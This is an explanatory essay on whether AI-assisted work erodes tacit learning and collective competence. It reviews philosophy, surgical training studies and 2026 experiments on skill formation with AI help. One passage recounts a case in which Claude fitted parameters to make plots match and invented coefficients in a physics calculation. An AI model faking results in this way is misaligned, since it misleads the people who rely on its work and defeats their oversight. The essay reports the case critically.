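# Does AI-assisted work make people collectively less capable? Lost tacit learning and the evidence so far

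## What exactly is the claim?

Many professions teach beginners by giving them routine work. Junior lawyers draft contracts, junior doctors read scans and graduate students debug code, and they improve partly because someone more experienced corrects them. Software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT and Claude, now does a growing share of that work. Some researchers and practitioners argue that this will make people collectively less capable. They predict that beginners will not become experts, experts will fall out of practice, and a profession or a whole society will become less competent even while it produces more.

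SLW's *How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path*, an article by a patent law firm, describes how patent attorneys used to learn the trade. A junior drafted a set of claims (the sentences that define what an invention covers), a partner criticised the draft heavily, and the junior rewrote it. After a few hundred rounds, the junior had judgement that he or she "could not fully explain but could absolutely use". AI now does much of the first-pass drafting, and new attorneys spend more of their time reviewing its output. The firm considers reviewing the harder skill, because it takes judgement to notice that a well-written argument cites no support. Juniors therefore need that judgement sooner, but do less of the work that used to build it. The article is the firm's account of its own experience and contains no measurements. It also promotes the firm's training software.

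### The terms

The junior attorney acquired *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words and that others acquire mainly through practice or close contact. *Explicit knowledge* is what people can write down and others can use by reading it, such as a patent office's filing rules. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Enrique Ide (2025) takes the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that an apprentice picks up rules of the art that even the master does not consciously know. Most skilled jobs need both kinds. In investment banking, Ide's example, filling in a financial model is largely standard procedure, while choosing the right model and noticing an anomaly that the procedure would miss take judgement. People also need enough tacit knowledge to apply even a good manual.

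Drafting patent claims was a *routine learning task*, meaning ordinary, often repetitive work that yields a product and trains the person doing it. AI can separate the product from the training, so two measures of ability matter here. *Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task with AI available, and *unaided performance* is how well the same person does that kind of task without it. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes people who perform at a high level because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI". *Skill formation* is the lasting gain in unaided performance that comes from doing or studying a task. *Carry-over* is the part of an AI-assisted gain that remains when the AI is gone. If an attorney's drafts score ten points higher with AI, and still score four points above their original level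 after the firm switches it off, the carry-over is four points.

*Deskilling* means losing a skill through lack of practice. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) also gives an older sense, in which a job comes to require less skill, whatever happens to the worker. *Never-skilling* means failing to acquire a skill because one never did the practice that builds it. Researchers can detect the loss of a skill by comparing experts with their own earlier performance, but beginners have no earlier level, so detecting never-skilling requires comparing them with similar beginners who learned without AI. Medical writers add *mis-skilling*, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) defines as acquiring a flawed competence that looks like genuine learning. A trainee who absorbs an AI system's mistakes is an example.

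*Collective competence* is what a profession, organisation or society can do, including training successors and noticing and repairing failures. It is not the average of its members' skills. *The Age of De-Skilling* (Bownds, 2025) quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who recalls the old observation that no one person knows how to make a pencil, which takes the combined skills of foresters, miners, chemists and lacquerers.

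Experiments on learning often report an *effect size*, written d or g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, so results can be compared across tests with different marking scales. Suppose students who practised with AI later average 55 on a test without it, students who practised alone average 60, and the typical spread within each group is 10 points. The effect size is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5, in favour of practising alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student who practised alone beats about 69 per cent of those who practised with AI.

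### Five premises

In its usual form the claim rests on five premises, though the people who make it seldom spell out all of them.

1. Expertise has a tacit part, and people form it by doing routine work.
2. AI removes that practice.
3. People who work this way become less able unaided, compared either with their earlier selves or with similar people who worked without AI.
4. Other learning does not make up the loss.
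5. Individual losses add up to a collective one.

Any one of these can fail by itself, and one failure is enough to stop the conclusion from following.

The premise that routine work builds expertise needs checking task by task, because some routine work teaches very little and a task's dullness is a poor guide to what it teaches. *Why do we do astrophysics?*, a white paper by the New York University astrophysicist David Hogg (2026), gives the example of long division. Schoolchildren may need it to grasp the concept, but after that they lose nothing by using a calculator. But Hogg thinks doctoral students should write code, read the literature and plot data themselves.

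The premise that technology removes practice did not hold in bomb disposal. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes the case in *How can we preserve human ability in the age of machines?* A specialist used to walk up to the device alone while the trainee waited in a bombproof truck a hundred metres away. After the US military adopted a remote-controlled robot in 2002, the two could sit side by side in the truck. The trainee drove the robot while the specialist asked questions and gave guidance. Beane calls this an exception and points out that the specialist could just as easily have kept the controller. If so, whether practice disappears depends a good deal on who holds the controls, and an employer can decide that.

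Working with AI may also leave people no less able to work without it. A learner might learn as much from questioning a good AI draft as from writing a poor one. Laurah Turner, a medical educator interviewed in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026), sees deskilling where AI replaces mental effort and "sparks of potential upskilling" where it demands effort.

Or the loss may be real, but other training may repair it. SLW has built a simulator in which trainees get AI-written work with deliberate flaws, along with the source documents, and have to find the flaws before anyone relies on the work. If such drills build judgement as effectively as drafting and being corrected did, the fourth premise fails for that firm. SLW gives no results that would show whether they do.

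Individual losses of skill also don't always add up to a collective loss. A society can do without a skill in most of its members if enough specialists keep it and the rest can reach them. But a collective loss can happen in more than one way. In Ide's mathematical model of an economy, automation can slow growth even when no entry-level jobs disappear and every novice still gets hands-on practice, because some novices end up working under less capable experts. Refuting the second premise would therefore not rule out a collective loss.

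All five premises could be true while output rises, since none of them is about output. Suppose that output equals a worker's unaided skill multiplied by whatever the tools add. If AI doubles what a given level of skill can produce, while average unaided skill falls by 30 per cent over a generation, output ends up 40 per cent higher (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). Similarly, in Ide's model an expert's skill multiplies the contribution of routine tasks, so better machines raise output at once, while any damage comes with the next generation of experts. The claim can therefore be tested by measuring how well people work without AI, or whether they notice when the AI is wrong, but not by counting contracts, papers or lines of code.

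### Who makes the claim

Versions of this worry are decades old. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Deskilling in the AI Age*, Harry Braverman argued in 1974 that management broke craft work into routine operations, moving knowledge from workers into systems and making labour cheaper. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation deprives operators of the practice they need for when they have to take over.

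For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane spent two years observing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In open surgery, trainees learned by taking on more and more of the operation. In robotic surgery they had a much smaller part, and residents got "ten to twenty times less practice", as Beane told UC Santa Barbara. Only a minority became competent, by specialising early and operating with less supervision than the rules required. The supply of experts fell relative to demand. A surgeon steers this sort of robot, so the study applies to AI only by analogy.

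The analogy is closer in chip design. In *The Skill Code* (2024), Beane describes senior engineers who used to rely on juniors for the simpler parts of an analysis and gave them feedback along the way. An AI tool now searches overnight through layouts that would take a superb engineer five or six days. Leaving the juniors out speeds up the work because they are slower, make more mistakes, and take up the expert's time with teaching. The chips are better and arrive sooner, but the firm and the profession build less skill. In Beane's account, this happens because the expert no longer needs the novice, even if nobody is lazy or trusts the tool too much.

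Economists ask who will pay for the training. Gary Becker's classic problem is that a firm has little reason to teach general skills if a rival can then hire the trainee away. Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, in Silicon Continent, explains that employers got round this because juniors earned money for the firm while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. *Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Luis Rayo, models what happens when AI does the menial tasks that juniors have done in return for training. Rayo's summary, in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), is that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI can also make a fully trained junior more valuable, and Garicano and Rayo conclude that training survives if that effect is large enough. This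 version of the claim concerns whether firms offer training posts at all, since juniors could learn as much as ever from each task and still lose out if firms stopped hiring them.

Physicians worry about AI's effect on established experts as well as beginners. In a Lancet article excerpted by Pakenham-Walsh (2025), Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol warn that handing clinical tasks and reasoning to AI could lead to deskilling, mis-skilling and never-skilling together. Scientific American cites a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey did not measure actual losses, and Cottingham found that data on such losses in medical education were few and often seemed contradictory.

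In early 2026 two astrophysicists applied the claim to graduate students. Hogg starts from the view that people become astrophysicists by doing new research, not by reading or taking classes, and that much of the craft (how to observe, process data and organise a project) never appears in the literature. Hogg adds Kant's moral premise that people are always ends and never merely means. A professor should therefore give a student a task because the student will benefit from it. Hogg is uncomfortable with the remark that an LLM does something "better than a graduate student" because it treats the student as labour.

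Hogg considers two extreme policies and rejects both. Under "let-them-cook", LLMs would design, carry out and write up most projects. Hogg roughly estimates that an LLM works about 100,000 times faster than a capable human team, and that some 10,000 copies could run on the computers US astronomers already control. Machines could produce papers at up to a billion times the rate of one person, and humans could do little except read them. Hogg sees astrophysics as something people do, so this would be its death, however good the papers were. Under "ban-and-punish", the field would outlaw LLMs, which Hogg thinks would violate academic freedom and require endless policing. Hogg believes there must be a middle way but admits not having found one.

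This reasoning may not extend far beyond astrophysics. It depends on Hogg's view that the students matter more than the answers because astrophysical results have no practical use. For example, it makes no practical difference whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. But a patient or a client does care about the answer, and Hogg concedes that there may be room for debate in sciences with practical value.

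Minas Karamanis illustrates the claim with two invented doctoral students in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (Ergosphere, 2026). Alice and Bob each get a project that would take their supervisor a month or two and should take a beginner a year. Alice reads the papers with a pencil in hand, gets stuck and debugs her own code. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the article. Each publishes one solid paper, so the department, which counts papers, sees no difference between them. Without the agent, though, Karamanis writes that Bob "is still a first-year student who hasn't started yet".

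The story illustrates how two people can perform equally well with AI but not without it. It isn't evidence that this happens, because Karamanis stipulates that Bob learned nothing, and the third premise is about how much a real Bob would learn. The essay also describes a real case, in which the physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude, Anthropic's LLM, through a theoretical calculation. Claude produced a complete draft in three days, but it was wrong. The model had adjusted parameters to make plots match and had invented coefficients. Schwartz caught the errors because, according to Karamanis, he had spent decades doing such calculations by hand, and the two-week project ended in a publishable paper. Karamanis concludes that competent supervision is the bottleneck and that beginners learn to supervise by doing what people call grunt work. Whether supervision stays the bottleneck depends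 on how AI develops. If models learn to catch such errors themselves, Bob will produce sound papers without becoming a better physicist.

### The main replies

Critics of the claim answer it in several ways. The economist David Autor (2024) observes that expertise is always changing, with typesetting and fur-trapping losing their value as oncology and software engineering appeared. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that the skills to protect are the fundamental ones, and that there seems to be nothing wrong with leaving arithmetic to a pocket calculator. *From de-skilling to up-skilling* makes an optimistic case for medicine, in which AI augments the physician. Janet Rafner, a management researcher quoted in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM, wants people "to move up the value chain" as machines take over the lower steps.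 Karamanis reports constantly hearing the rebuttal "just wait", meaning that the errors that make expert supervision necessary will disappear as the models improve.

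## How does routine work produce tacit knowledge?

The first premise is that experts know things they cannot fully put into words, and that they learned those things by doing routine work. There is good evidence that tacit knowledge exists, but how much of it comes from routine work is less clear and varies by task. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether people can gain judgement "without the sweat equity of grunt work".

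### Knowing how and knowing that

The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea of tacit knowledge in 1966: "We know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Ide quotes, adds that a complete set of instructions for any technique would be too expensive to write.

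The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction two decades earlier. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) complained that philosophers either ignored know-how or tried to reduce it to knowledge of facts. He argued that this reduction leads to a regress. If acting intelligently meant first consulting a rule and then applying it, nobody could ever start, because a person can choose and apply a rule well or badly, and doing that intelligently would require another rule. People must therefore be able to do some things intelligently without consulting a rule first.

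Philosophers still argue about whether knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts. Snowdon questioned the distinction in a 2003 address, *Knowing How and Knowing That*. The worry about AI doesn't depend on the answer, because even if knowing how to tie a reef knot turned out to be knowledge of facts, most people would still have to tie a few to get it.

Tacit knowledge also goes unwritten for different reasons. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides it into three kinds, and Chicago Reference's description of his book on the subject explains them using the example of cycling. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and a cyclist needs it to get through traffic. *Relational* tacit knowledge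 is what someone could describe in principle, but nobody has yet made the effort. Better manuals can preserve relational knowledge, but somatic knowledge takes physical practice, and collective knowledge takes time among people who already have it.

### The TEA laser

Collins began with a study of laser builders, *The TEA Set* (1974). In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much above half that pressure. The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric"), as it became known, was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could put together the simple version in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and also interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

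Nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was soon a considerable literature on it. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

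Some of the missing information was mundane. One laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that everybody then thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist recognised this only from previous experience. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. But a second British laboratory had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had one that used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

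The laboratories were also competing and withheld information, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article always shows that its authors did something but never enables anyone else to do it. Collins also warned that the case probably suited his thesis unusually well, since the field was too new for anyone to have learned the skills as a student. And the knowledge about the transformer and the electrodes looks relational, because anyone could have written it down once somebody had noticed what mattered.

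The people learning to build the laser were also trained physicists. They needed contact with someone who had built one and several attempts, but not years of routine work. The study is therefore much better evidence that expertise is partly tacit than that routine work produces the tacit part.

A study of nurses comes closer to ordinary work. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter on nurses in newborn intensive care. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. The researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the cues they were using. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall later turned the cues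 into a training programme for new nurses. So some tacit knowledge can be written down and taught, but in this case nurses first had to acquire it by looking after many sick babies.

### From repetition to skill

Psychologists have described several ways repeated work could produce tacit knowledge. The best known is *chunking*, in which people learn to see many details as one familiar pattern. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost nearly all of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master was remembering patterns rather than single pieces. Kahneman and Klein report Chase and Simon's estimate that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and need about a decade of serious play to learn them.

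Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Klein and his colleagues found something similar when they studied the commanders of firefighting crews. The commanders usually thought of only one option, which their experience had brought to mind, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders then imagined carrying it out and changed it only if it seemed likely to fail.

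Repetition also makes parts of a task automatic. A learner driver has to think about the pedals, the mirror and the gears, which leaves little attention for the traffic. After enough practice, using the pedals takes almost no attention. Similarly, a lawyer who no longer has to think about what a normal indemnity clause looks like can focus on what is unusual about the one they are reviewing.

People also learn from their own mistakes in routine work. Someone who writes a program and sees it crash learns that some belief about the program was false, and has to work out which. Reading a working program doesn't reveal such false beliefs. Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, argues that people learn new skills only if they struggle near the limits of their ability and recover from mistakes with limited help.

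Feedback over many cases also teaches people how far to trust a hunch, which psychologists call *calibration*. Confidence alone is a poor guide to whether a hunch is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out. Figures from the officer school showed that his predictions were almost useless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

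A mentor can give feedback that the work itself would provide late or not at all. A badly drafted patent claim may do no harm until a court case ten years later, but a partner can mark it up the same afternoon. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) of software engineers at a Fortune 500 firm, which used office closures and later return-to-office orders to compare engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who did not. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

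People can pick up patterns by watching others, but they have to commit to an answer to learn from their own errors or find out how good their hunches are. So it may matter a great deal whether a trainee sees the AI's answer before or after giving their own.

### How much does lost practice cost?

People tend to get faster at a task quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom (1981) found that a single formula, the *power law of practice*, fitted many records of this, from rolling cigars to reading inverted text:

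T = a·N^(−b)

Here T is the time a person takes to do the Nth job, a is the time for the first job, and b sets how fast the person improves. If the first job takes 60 minutes and b is 0.3, the hundredth takes 60 × 100^(−0.3), or about 15 minutes. If AI does nine jobs in ten, the worker has done only ten of the hundred and still needs about 30 minutes.

| Jobs that have come in | Minutes per job, if the worker did them all | Minutes per job, if AI did nine in ten |
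|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 15 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 15 |

With these numbers, a worker who loses 90 per cent of the practice takes twice as long without AI, rather than ten times as long. A worker who loses half the practice has done 50 repetitions after a hundred jobs and needs about 19 minutes instead of 15. But a worker whose AI does nine jobs in ten won't get down to 15 minutes until a thousand jobs have come in. At a hundred jobs a year, that takes ten years instead of one.

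The example assumes that people learn nothing from the jobs AI does. If checking a job taught a quarter as much as doing it, the 90 checked jobs would count as 22.5 repetitions, and the worker would need about 21 minutes per job after the first hundred. Experiments with AI have begun to measure that fraction.

The formula is only approximate. Andrew Heathcote and colleagues (2000) found that an exponential curve usually fitted individual learners better, and that the power law arose partly from averaging people together. The formula also treats every job as the same and ignores forgetting. Most seriously, it measures speed but not judgement. A fast worker may still fail to notice that a contract is unusual, that the standard method doesn't fit or that the client has asked the wrong question.

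Lost practice could harm judgement far more than speed. Suppose that one contract in fifty contains a particular trap. Someone who reads a hundred contracts has an 87 per cent chance of seeing the trap at least once, while someone who reads ten has an 18 per cent chance. The second reader is half as fast, but the more serious problem is that they have probably never seen the trap, and missing it could ruin a client. An AI system that handled the ordinary contracts and passed on the strange ones could instead give a junior more experience of traps than juniors used to get. The junior would still need to have read enough ordinary contracts to recognise what was strange about the others.

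### Desirable difficulties

Doing well in practice is not a reliable sign of learning. The psychologist Robert Bjork (1994) introduced the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that slow people down or cause more errors during practice but help them remember later. Examples include spacing out practice sessions, mixing different kinds of problems, and trying to recall an answer instead of rereading it.

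In a small experiment, Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007) taught college students to calculate the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. Some students practised one solid at a time, and others got the same problems shuffled. During practice, the students who took one solid at a time solved 89 per cent of the problems, while the shuffled group solved 60 per cent. On a test a week later, they solved only 20 per cent, while the shuffled group solved 63 per cent. Students who practised one solid at a time had never had to work out which formula to use.

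Routine work often creates such difficulties by accident. Cases arrive in no particular order, days or weeks apart, and nobody has labelled them with the right method. An AI tool that sorts the cases and suggests a method removes those difficulties, and the work goes better that day. But Bjork calls a difficulty desirable only if the learner can overcome it, and a beginner who doesn't know how to start may learn more from a hint than from another hour of being stuck.

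### Which repetition teaches?

Much routine work teaches very little, and some research on expertise suggests this is normal. Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer (1993) studied violin students at a music academy in Berlin. By age 18, the best had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, the good ones about 5,300, and those training to be music teachers about 3,400. The researchers attributed expertise to *deliberate practice*, meaning exercises that target a particular weakness, require full concentration, give immediate feedback and let the learner try again.

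They contrasted this with paid work, where people have to perform well immediately, so they stick to methods they trust and avoid others that might fail. If that is right, the first premise is doubtful. Ordinary work would mostly keep people at the level they had reached, and a profession that gave its routine work to AI could train beginners with exercises instead. Long experience does not guarantee better performance. Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of physicians and found that in about half of them, doctors who had been in practice longer did worse on every outcome measured.

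Brooke Macnamara and colleagues (2014) combined many studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26 per cent of the differences in performance in games and 21 per cent in music, but less than 1 per cent in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of those studies counted practice that didn't meet his definition of deliberate. Few professionals have a coach and a set of exercises anyway. Beane cites a 2011 survey by the consultancy Accenture in which only one worker in five had learned any new job skills through formal training in the previous five years. The other four presumably learned any new job skills by working.

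Kahneman and Klein offer a way to tell which work is likely to teach judgement. Klein admired experts' intuitions and Kahneman collected their errors, but they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Trustworthy intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. For example, a burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, but there is no usable public sign of where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on it.

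These conditions fit the evidence on different professions quite well. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau (1992), which found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers and accountants, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because a person can be expert at one part of a job and not another. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but bad at spotting fraud.

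Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the infection himself.

The first premise therefore holds for only some routine work. A task is likely to build judgement if similar cues recur and the learner has to commit to an answer and soon finds out whether it was right. If nobody ever finds out, people were not learning much from the task, so little expertise is lost by giving it to AI. Kahneman and Klein favour algorithms for approving personal loans, where defaults are rare and loan officers predict them poorly.

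The same job can include routine work that builds skill and routine work that teaches little, as at a bank that Beane describes. Callen Anthony of New York University found that junior analysts there increasingly just pulled reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted them. In one group, juniors and seniors instead did the analysis together. This was slower and led to mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how to run a whole valuation. They also discovered that software packages people had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. The juniors in the other groups also did plenty of routine work, but it was the part that taught them less about valuation.

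### Surgical residents and the robot

Surgery nearly meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Anatomy is fairly regular, many errors are immediately visible, and a senior surgeon is there to correct them. Beane's (2018) fieldwork on robotic surgery, in which he observed hundreds of operations, is therefore a useful test of what happens when trainees lose most of their practice but still see the work.

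Axios' *AI unready* (2019) explains that open surgery takes at least four hands, so the surgeon needs a resident (a qualified doctor training in a specialty) to pull and hold. With the da Vinci robot, one surgeon can do the whole operation from a console. Beane describes a senior resident, Kristen, who leads much of an open prostate operation with her supervisor's hands beside hers. Six months later, in a robotic prostate operation, she is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes of the four hours. Her supervisor knows that she needs the practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes. If she makes a mistake, he can take back control by tapping a screen.

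Residents like Kristen spent hours watching an expert operate with the robot, but for most of them watching was not enough to learn the skill. They finished their training "licensed to use it, but not practiced", as Beane told Axios. Lack of console time was one cause. Another was that the curriculum had too little time for both open and robotic surgery, and some residents mastered neither.

Some people did learn by watching. The best scrub technicians, who prepare patients and pass instruments, had paid close attention through thousands of operations. Some residents quietly asked them, rather than the surgeon, whether the pressure in the patient's abdomen was unusual or when to clear away smoke. These questions are about recognising a situation, and nobody in Beane's account learned to dissect around a nerve by watching. People who mainly review AI's work might likewise learn to recognise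 problems without learning to do the work, though the comparison is only suggestive.

The few residents who did become competent found other ways to practise. They specialised early, which left them with less general training. *Shadow Learning* reports that they rehearsed away from patients more than their teachers thought proper, and that some recorded and annotated expert operations. They also sought out less expert supervisors. Urology residents, for example, rotated into departments whose senior surgeons knew less about the robot than they did. Those surgeons were impressed by the residents' training, were less able to see their mistakes, and let them operate.

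This supports the premise that surgeons need to do the work to learn it, since most trainees who lost the practice did not become competent and the successful ones worked hard to replace it. But Beane did not randomly assign residents to more or less practice, so those who sought it out may already have been more gifted or more determined. Their rehearsals also suggest that trainees can learn part of the skill away from the operating table.

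Surgical robots now log who is operating, so researchers can measure how widely trainees' practice varies. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59 lung operations at one academic centre. Some of the researchers work for the robot's manufacturer. Senior trainees had control for 23 per cent of the time the instruments were in use, and juniors for 2 per cent. Seniors did the largest share when cutting a ligament below the lung (42 per cent) and the smallest when freeing the pulmonary artery (14 per cent), where a mistake is most dangerous. Operations in which trainees did more were not significantly longer or more expensive, though patients lost slightly more blood. With so few cases, this is weak evidence against supervisors' worry that trainees slow operations down.

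The result was very different in a community hospital programme. In *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024) compared residents' estimates of how much of each operation they had done with the console logs for 66 general operations, most often hernia repairs. The residents thought they had typically done 26 to 50 per cent of an operation, but the logs showed 51 to 75 per cent. Juniors did no more than a quarter. The programme had 13 participants, and the sample included only operations that residents had chosen to report. Still, if residents underestimate how much they do, accounts that rely on interviews, as part of Beane's does, may overstate the loss.

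Both hospitals gave the trainee a second console, so the equipment does not explain the difference. Lung surgery is riskier than hernia repair, and supervisors let trainees do less of it. Trainees were also doing a smaller share of the surgery for reasons other than robots. Guo and colleagues cite records from US veterans' hospitals in which residents were the main surgeon in 3.7 per cent of chest operations in 2004 and 0.5 per cent by 2019. Robots arrived in chest surgery during those years, but they suspect that publishing hospitals' results has also made senior surgeons reluctant to hand over difficult steps.

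Some of the loss may be temporary, because supervisors who have not yet mastered a robot themselves have less skill to pass on and more reason to keep the controls. In *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, an Italian survey of trainees and young surgeons, 46 per cent of those in general surgery said that experienced surgeons did not tutor them adequately, compared with 14 per cent in urology. Beane describes urology as the specialty with by far the most experience with robots. In his doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, he expected rule-bending to matter most in the first ten to twenty years after a technology reorganises surgical work.

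## Do people learn less from a task when AI helps them do it?

A surgical resident who never controls the robot gets no practice at operating, but someone who uses AI for desk work may still get a good deal of practice, because they decide what to ask for, read the output and judge whether it is good enough. The third premise of the claim, as it applies to beginners, is that they learn less by working this way than by doing the whole task themselves.

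In 2026 several research groups tested this on adults in single sessions. They usually assigned people at random to do a task with or without AI, so that the two groups should be about equally able and motivated, and then tested everyone without AI. The results range from a large loss in learning to a small gain. They probably differ partly because the studies varied in what they tested afterwards and in how much reason people had to try.

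### Learning something new

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment that resembled learning on the job. They recruited 52 people, mostly freelance or professional software developers, who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, using the instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs.

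The AI group scored lower, with an effect size of 0.74. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average developer who worked without AI scored higher than about 77 per cent of those who had it. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 26 people. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.2 to 1.3.

Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 17 per cent, which doesn't match their other figures. The groups' averages differed by 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or 15.4 per cent of the available marks. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 and 67 per cent in its summary of the study, but describes its chart as showing about 50 and 65, which fits the 4.15 points. The phrase "17% lower" in the summary is also ambiguous, because the gap is in percentage points, and the AI group scored nearly a quarter lower relative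 to the other group's average. The effect size doesn't depend on any of these figures.

The AI group wasn't clearly faster either. It took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time before finishing the second program, while everyone with AI finished it, so the averages probably understate the time saved. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that about half of the AI group also spent time retyping some or all of the assistant's code instead of pasting it. Goedecke calculates that without these people the AI users were 25 per cent faster. Retyping doesn't seem to have helped people learn, since those who did it scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted.

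Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it made more mistakes. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many errors were typos, but others, such as calling a function without making the program wait for its result, came from misunderstanding how Trio works. The quiz gap was widest on the debugging questions, which fits this explanation, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

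In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults logic puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Everyone first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could buy help, and then everyone worked alone again. Comparing the two periods of solo work let the researchers see how much each group improved. The helper was a simple simulation, not a language model, and each request revealed the correct position of one object, with no explanation. A solved puzzle earned 15 cents, and each request cost one group 1.5 cents and the other 2.7 cents.

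People got much better at these puzzles with practice. Those who never asked for help went from placing 2.0 objects correctly per minute to 3.9. The group with no helper gained 1.95 objects per minute, the group with expensive help 1.66 and the group with cheap help 1.32. In the earlier example about the power law of practice, a worker's speed depended on how much an AI-assisted job teaches compared with one done alone. Here, 20 minutes with cheap help taught about two-thirds as much as 20 minutes without help. People in the cheap-help group asked for help fewer than seven times on average, so they still did much of the work themselves. A puzzle they handed over entirely would presumably teach them less.

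The difference in gains passed only a lenient statistical test. Response times give clearer evidence. In the last round all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group with no helper and 87 for the group with expensive help. Some of this may be chance, since it would be a little surprising if a price difference of about one cent changed how much people learned.

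*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable difference in learning between people who had AI help and people who didn't. The participants were beginners at Othello, a game in which two players trap and flip each other's discs on a 64-square board. Each person played the end of a game against a computer, 111 with help from GPT-5.5 and 100 without. The researchers gave the assistant the best move at every turn and instructed it to coach players, but allowed it to give the move to anyone who asked. Players with AI finished that game with 27.3 discs on average, and players without it finished with 21.5.

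Both groups then played two new endings alone, which called for similar strategy but different moves, so nobody could succeed by remembering the assistant's answers. The AI group averaged 0.25 discs more (an effect size of 0.08), with a confidence interval from 0.58 discs fewer to 1.09 more (effect sizes of about −0.19 to 0.35). A learning loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found is therefore very unlikely in this setting, although a small one is possible.

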